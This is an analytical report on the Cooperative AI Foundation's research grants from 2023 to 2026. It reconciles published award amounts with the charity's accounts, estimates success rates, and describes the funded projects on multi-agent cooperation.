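Applicants could use AI to help draft their proposals, but the lead researcher remained responsible for accuracy. The funders did not accept letters of support, so applicants could not use endorsements from well-known colleagues.

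### Who makes the decisions in 2026

The partners have published little about how they choose projects together. They consider the applications jointly, but the call page does not explain whether one panel ranks all the proposals or each funder chooses its own, or what happens if the funders disagree. If CAIF's threshold is still £50,000, its trustees would have to approve any larger grant from CAIF's own money.

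The page describes no pre-proposal stage and no chance to revise a proposal after reviewers' comments. The joint call therefore seems to have dropped the central feature of CAIF's 2025 reform. This may be because several funders would have found it difficult to organise a longer exchange with applicants between an August deadline and autumn decisions.

Two of the five trustees listed on CAIF's website, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work at Google DeepMind, so the two organizations are also not fully independent of each other. The call page has no conflict-of-interest rules for people in their position, or for applicants who already work with one of the funders.

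## How many proposals were funded, and how much was awarded?

CAIF funded three of the roughly 350 proposals it received in 2024, for a total of £657,000. It has published much less about the later calls. Of the grants it had announced by July 2025, only one certainly came from the 2025 call. As of late October 2026, it had not announced any awards from the joint call on its blog.

| Year | Applications to open calls | Open-call awards | Other grants |
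|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None decided | None | £1,811,577 |
| 2024 | Just over 350 | Three, worth £657,000 (£678,818 in the accounts) | £349,420, mostly for PhD fellowships |
| 2025 | Not published | At least one, worth about £49,000 | Three of uncertain origin, worth about £220,000; four more that CAIF had not yet named in July 2025 |
| 2026 | Not published | None announced by late October | Not published |

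The 2025 sums are approximate because CAIF made most of those grants in dollars or Swedish kronor. The conversions here use $1.30 and 13 kronor to the pound.

### Grants in 2023, before the open calls

In its accounts for 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation recorded £1,811,577 in grants, compared with £12,750 for the second half of 2022. The money went to eight universities and one individual. The foundation also lists the projects on its website, usually with amounts in the currency of the award, so readers can compare the two records.

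| Recipient | Researchers and subject | Award on the website | Sum in the 2023 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh: how people judge whether an agent is helping or hindering | $500,000 | £392,695 |
| Washington and California (Berkeley) | Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine: negotiation and deception in language models | $450,000 | £353,426, in two equal parts |
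| Carnegie Mellon | Vincent Conitzer: a laboratory on the foundations of cooperative AI | $500,000, from 2021 | £308,855 |
| Harvard | Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes: a leading agent that induces others to cooperate | $140,000 | £293,158 for both Harvard projects |
| Harvard | Ariel Procaccia: AI that serves a group with differing preferences | $233,264 | Included above |
| Cornell | Joseph Halpern: what it means for agents to share an intention | $123,682 | £194,277 |
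| Bonn | Wolfram Barfuss: when learning agents start to cooperate spontaneously | €172,000 | £149,122 |
| MIT | Dylan Hadfield-Menell: a contest for cooperative agents | $134,175 | £110,044 |
| Individual grant | Akbir Khan, at University College London: agents that influence how others learn | £10,000 | £10,000 |

Most of these figures agree. The Stanford award, the combined total of the two Harvard awards, and the joint award to Washington and Berkeley all match the accounts at the same exchange rate, about $1.273 to the pound.

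The figure for Cornell's grant in the accounts does not match the one on the website. At the same exchange rate, £194,277 is $247,364, exactly twice the website's figure. CAIF may have published one year's funding for a two-year project, or the accounts may include the grant twice, in which case the total for 2023 would be about £97,000 too high. CAIF has not explained the difference, and either seems possible.

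The £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon was probably the balance of an older grant, although the trustees described the whole £1.8 million as new approvals. The website lists only one grant to Carnegie Mellon, the $500,000 that CAIF announced before it became a charity, and £308,855 is worth about $393,000 at the same rate. If the £308,855 was part of that grant, CAIF's new awards in 2023 came to about £1.5 million.

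### Three awards from about 350 applications

The Cooperative AI Foundation received "a little more than 350" applications over the four deadlines in 2024. It funded three, a success rate of about 0.9%. It had also asked for revisions to two more projects, worth about £170,000 together. Funding both would raise the rate to about 1.4%.

These rates are very low, but they understate the chances of a proposal within the call's scope, because most applications were outside it. CAIF did not publish the number within scope. If it were 70, an invented figure for illustration, about 4% of those would have succeeded, or 7% with the two revised projects. The rates are also per application rather than per person, and some applicants resubmitted rejected proposals.

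CAIF's PhD fellowship was much less selective. It received 150 applications in its first year, and CAIF offered places to 16 people, or about one in nine.

The average award from the 2024 call was £219,000. Adding the two pending projects would lower it to about £165,000, because they were much smaller.

CAIF made few awards even though it had money for more. It had planned to commit up to £1.57 million to new research funding in 2024, depending on how many good proposals it received. The three awards used 42% of that amount, and the two pending projects would have brought the share to 53%. The plan also allowed for fellowships and minor grants, and everything CAIF recorded as a grant that year came to about 65% of the planned maximum. CAIF ended the year with reserves of £2.72 million, although its policy required only about £150,000.

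The open call's three awards were also worth only a little over a third as much as the grants CAIF recorded for 2023, when it had probably found most recipients through direct contact. The comparison is slightly unfair, since researchers already in touch with CAIF's staff would have known what it wanted. But it suggests that the open call did not, in its first year, uncover a large supply of fundable work that CAIF had been missing.

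### The three projects from the 2024 call

The largest award, $347,424, went to Mithun Chakraborty and Michael P. Wellman at the University of Michigan. They set out to develop standard ways of measuring how cooperative a new AI agent is when the participants' interests partly conflict. Their measures concentrate on outcomes, because a test of attitudes alone would miss some failures. For instance, an agent might give weight to the welfare of others but overlook a trade that would benefit everyone. The project runs from 2024 to 2026 and covers both agents built on language models and agents that learn by trial and error.

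Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington received $293,574 to study, also from 2024 to 2026, how self-interested AI agents develop norms of cooperation. The project includes building test environments around shared resources. For example, agents might fish the same lake, where each gains by catching more but the fish run out if all of them do so. Kleiman-Weiner wanted to find out which norms emerge, when they do, and how far communication helps create and maintain them.

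Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard received $213,707 for work from 2024 to 2027 on AI that supports negotiators in humanitarian crises. The project is about how negotiators with more than one humanitarian goal form coalitions over several rounds. Researchers often study such negotiations as games in which players form coalitions, but they look for the best final grouping. In this project, learning agents would develop strategies, and language models would extract the important facts from case files. The plan was to test the method first with ordinary people in invented scenarios and then with teams of frontline negotiators.

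The 2026 joint call excluded tools for human negotiation, so the Harvard project would not have fitted it. The other two projects are closer to that call's focus on how groups of agents behave.

All three awards went to American universities, although the call was open to individuals worldwide. Three awards are too few to show a preference, and CAIF has not published where the other applicants were based.

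### Why CAIF's accounts show more than £657,000 for 2024

CAIF's accounts give £1,028,238 as the total for grants in 2024. Someone who compared this with the £657,000 might conclude that CAIF had funded other research proposals without announcing them, but most of the difference is money for students:

| Recipient or purpose in the 2024 accounts | Sum |
|---|---|
| PhD fellowships | £278,142 |
| University of Michigan | £276,001 |
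| University of Washington | £233,416 |
| Harvard University | £169,401 |
| MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers | £54,544 |
| Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, a research organisation | £14,533 |
| MLChallenges | £1,495 |
| Conference attendance | £706 |
| **Total** | **£1,028,238** |

The three university grants add up to £678,818, which is still £21,818 more than the published total. The difference is almost certainly due to exchange rates, because CAIF made the awards in dollars and its accounting policy is to convert each transaction at that day's rate. It is fairly clear from the website which projects these grants funded. Harvard had three grants from CAIF, but the two earlier ones match the 2023 accounts, so the 2024 sum must be for Doshi-Velez's project.

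| University | Award on the website | Sum in the accounts | Dollars per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | $347,424 | £276,001 | 1.259 |
| Washington | $293,574 | £233,416 | 1.258 |
| Harvard | $213,707 | £169,401 | 1.262 |
| Total | $854,705 | £678,818 | 1.259 |

The rates differ slightly, as they would if CAIF had recorded the grants on different days. Converting the same dollar total to £657,000 requires a rate of about $1.30 to the pound. Both rates are realistic for 2024, when the pound traded between about $1.23 and $1.34.

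CAIF's 2025 call page provides some further evidence that it was using a rate of $1.30 to the pound. The page put its largest grant so far at £385,000. The largest grants on its website are $500,000, or £384,615 at that rate. So CAIF probably converted all its dollar awards at one round exchange rate when it wrote for the public, and the two totals are for the same three grants.

The £657,000 figure is the better one to quote for the call because CAIF uses it consistently. Tilli (2025) repeated it in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* as the value of the year's new grants. The accounts are better for adding up what CAIF spent because they are audited and include every grant.

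### How large is a typical grant?

CAIF told applicants in 2025 that its grants so far had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median close to £150,000. These figures are a poor guide to what succeeds in an open call, because they cover CAIF's whole history, including grants it made before its first open call. Those earlier grants include the £10,000 one, which went to Khan in 2023, and both $500,000 grants.

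CAIF's median of "close to" £150,000 may not include the 2024 awards. The ten earlier grants on the website have a median of about £158,000, converting at $1.30 to the pound and using the accounts' figure for Bonn. Adding the three awards from the 2024 call raises it to about £166,000. Either could count as "close to" £150,000, but the first is nearer. Vota's notice had already given the £150,000 figure in July 2024, before that year's rounds were over.

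All three open-call awards were above the median. A 2025 applicant who assumed that successful requests were normally about £150,000 would have asked for less than any of the previous year's winners received. But three awards are too few to show that CAIF prefers larger budgets. The two pending projects came to about £170,000 together, so both must have been fairly small.

### Awards from the 2025 call

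CAIF published five grants in July 2025. One of them, Doshi-Velez's, belongs to 2024, so adding up the two years could count it twice. CAIF linked only one of the other four to a particular call.

That was the early-career grant to Sophia Hatz, who received 639,830 Swedish kronor (about £49,000, or half the track's maximum) to find practical ways of measuring how well AI systems can coerce others. She also planned to model the risks at different levels of this ability. The project closely fits CAIF's first priority area for 2025, because some of the abilities behind coercion also help with cooperation.

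CAIF did not explain how it chose the other three projects, so their origin is partly a matter of guesswork:

| Recipient | Award | Subject | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How AI agents acquire goals such as spite | 2025 call |
| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | Agents that adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners | 2024 call, after revision |
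| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | 373,000 kronor | Risks to international security from interacting agents | Direct arrangement |

Taylor's project is about whether an AI model is more likely to acquire a goal in later training if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal. Spite was one of CAIF's examples in its second priority area for 2025, and the project runs from 2025 to 2026. These facts suggest, but don't prove, that the project came from the January round.

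Vinitsky's project is dated 2024 to 2025, but the grant is in neither the 2023 nor the 2024 accounts. It may be one of the two proposals that CAIF sent back for revision in 2024 and then approved in 2025, which would explain its absence. The amount also fits, since $150,974 is about £116,000 and the two pending projects together were worth about £170,000. If this guess is right, the 2024 call produced at least four awards, and its success rate rises to about 1.1%.

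The project would give an agent a varied set of strategies and only a few interactions to learn how its new partners behave. It would favour strategies that are simple to describe, on the theory that these are easier to learn and coordinate on. Vinitsky planned to test the agent in Welfare Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players form coalitions, and to check whether exploitative players could take advantage of it.

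SIPRI's grant looks least like an open-call award. It funded a preliminary study in 2025, meant partly to raise diplomats' awareness of the subject and partly to help design a possible larger project. The call excluded advocacy, so it seems more likely that the foundation arranged the grant directly with SIPRI.

CAIF had made four more grants in 2025 that it had not described by 22 July. Some or all of them may have come from the January round. CAIF's blog now dates its general list of grants 20 April 2026, so that list is the best place to look for them.

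No success rate can be calculated for 2025, because CAIF does not appear to have published how many pre-proposals it received or how many applicants it invited to the second stage. The number of awards is also uncertain. If all four undescribed grants came from the call, along with Hatz's and Taylor's, there were six awards, double the three made in 2024. The total value may not have been higher, though, since Hatz's and Taylor's grants together come to only about £124,000.

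CAIF's "2025 Impact Report" covers its activities only up to the end of 2024, and as of late October 2026 its blog listed no later impact report. The trustees' report for 2025 should be more useful, because CAIF's accounts name the institutions it funds. In January 2026 the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* ended with 2024, but charities have ten months after the end of their financial year to file, so CAIF had until 31 October 2026.

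### Results of the 2026 joint call

The 2026 partners do not appear to have published any awards or the number of applications.

It is also unclear how much the partners will spend. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* describes "a new $10m fund", but both CAIF and Google DeepMind wrote "up to" $10 million in their launch announcements. The partners could therefore award less if they receive too few good proposals, as CAIF did in 2024. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at the maximum of $1 million, or 33 at the lower tier's maximum of $300,000. Either would far exceed the three awards of 2024, worth about $855,000 together.

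CAIF contributes a separate amount, which the partners have not disclosed. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*, some awards may use money from Google.org, and recipients of that money must release their code under an open-source licence within three months of writing it. Researchers who do not accept such conditions can still receive money from Schmidt Sciences, ARIA or CAIF. Google DeepMind is not on that list, so any money from Google may come entirely through Google.org.

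CAIF is probably not providing most of the $10 million. Its income in 2024 was £2.37 million, and its reserves at the end of that year were about $3.4 million, or about a third of the fund. It may have raised more since then, but it has staff, events and fellowships to pay for. Its accounts for 2026, due by the end of October 2027, should show how much it committed.
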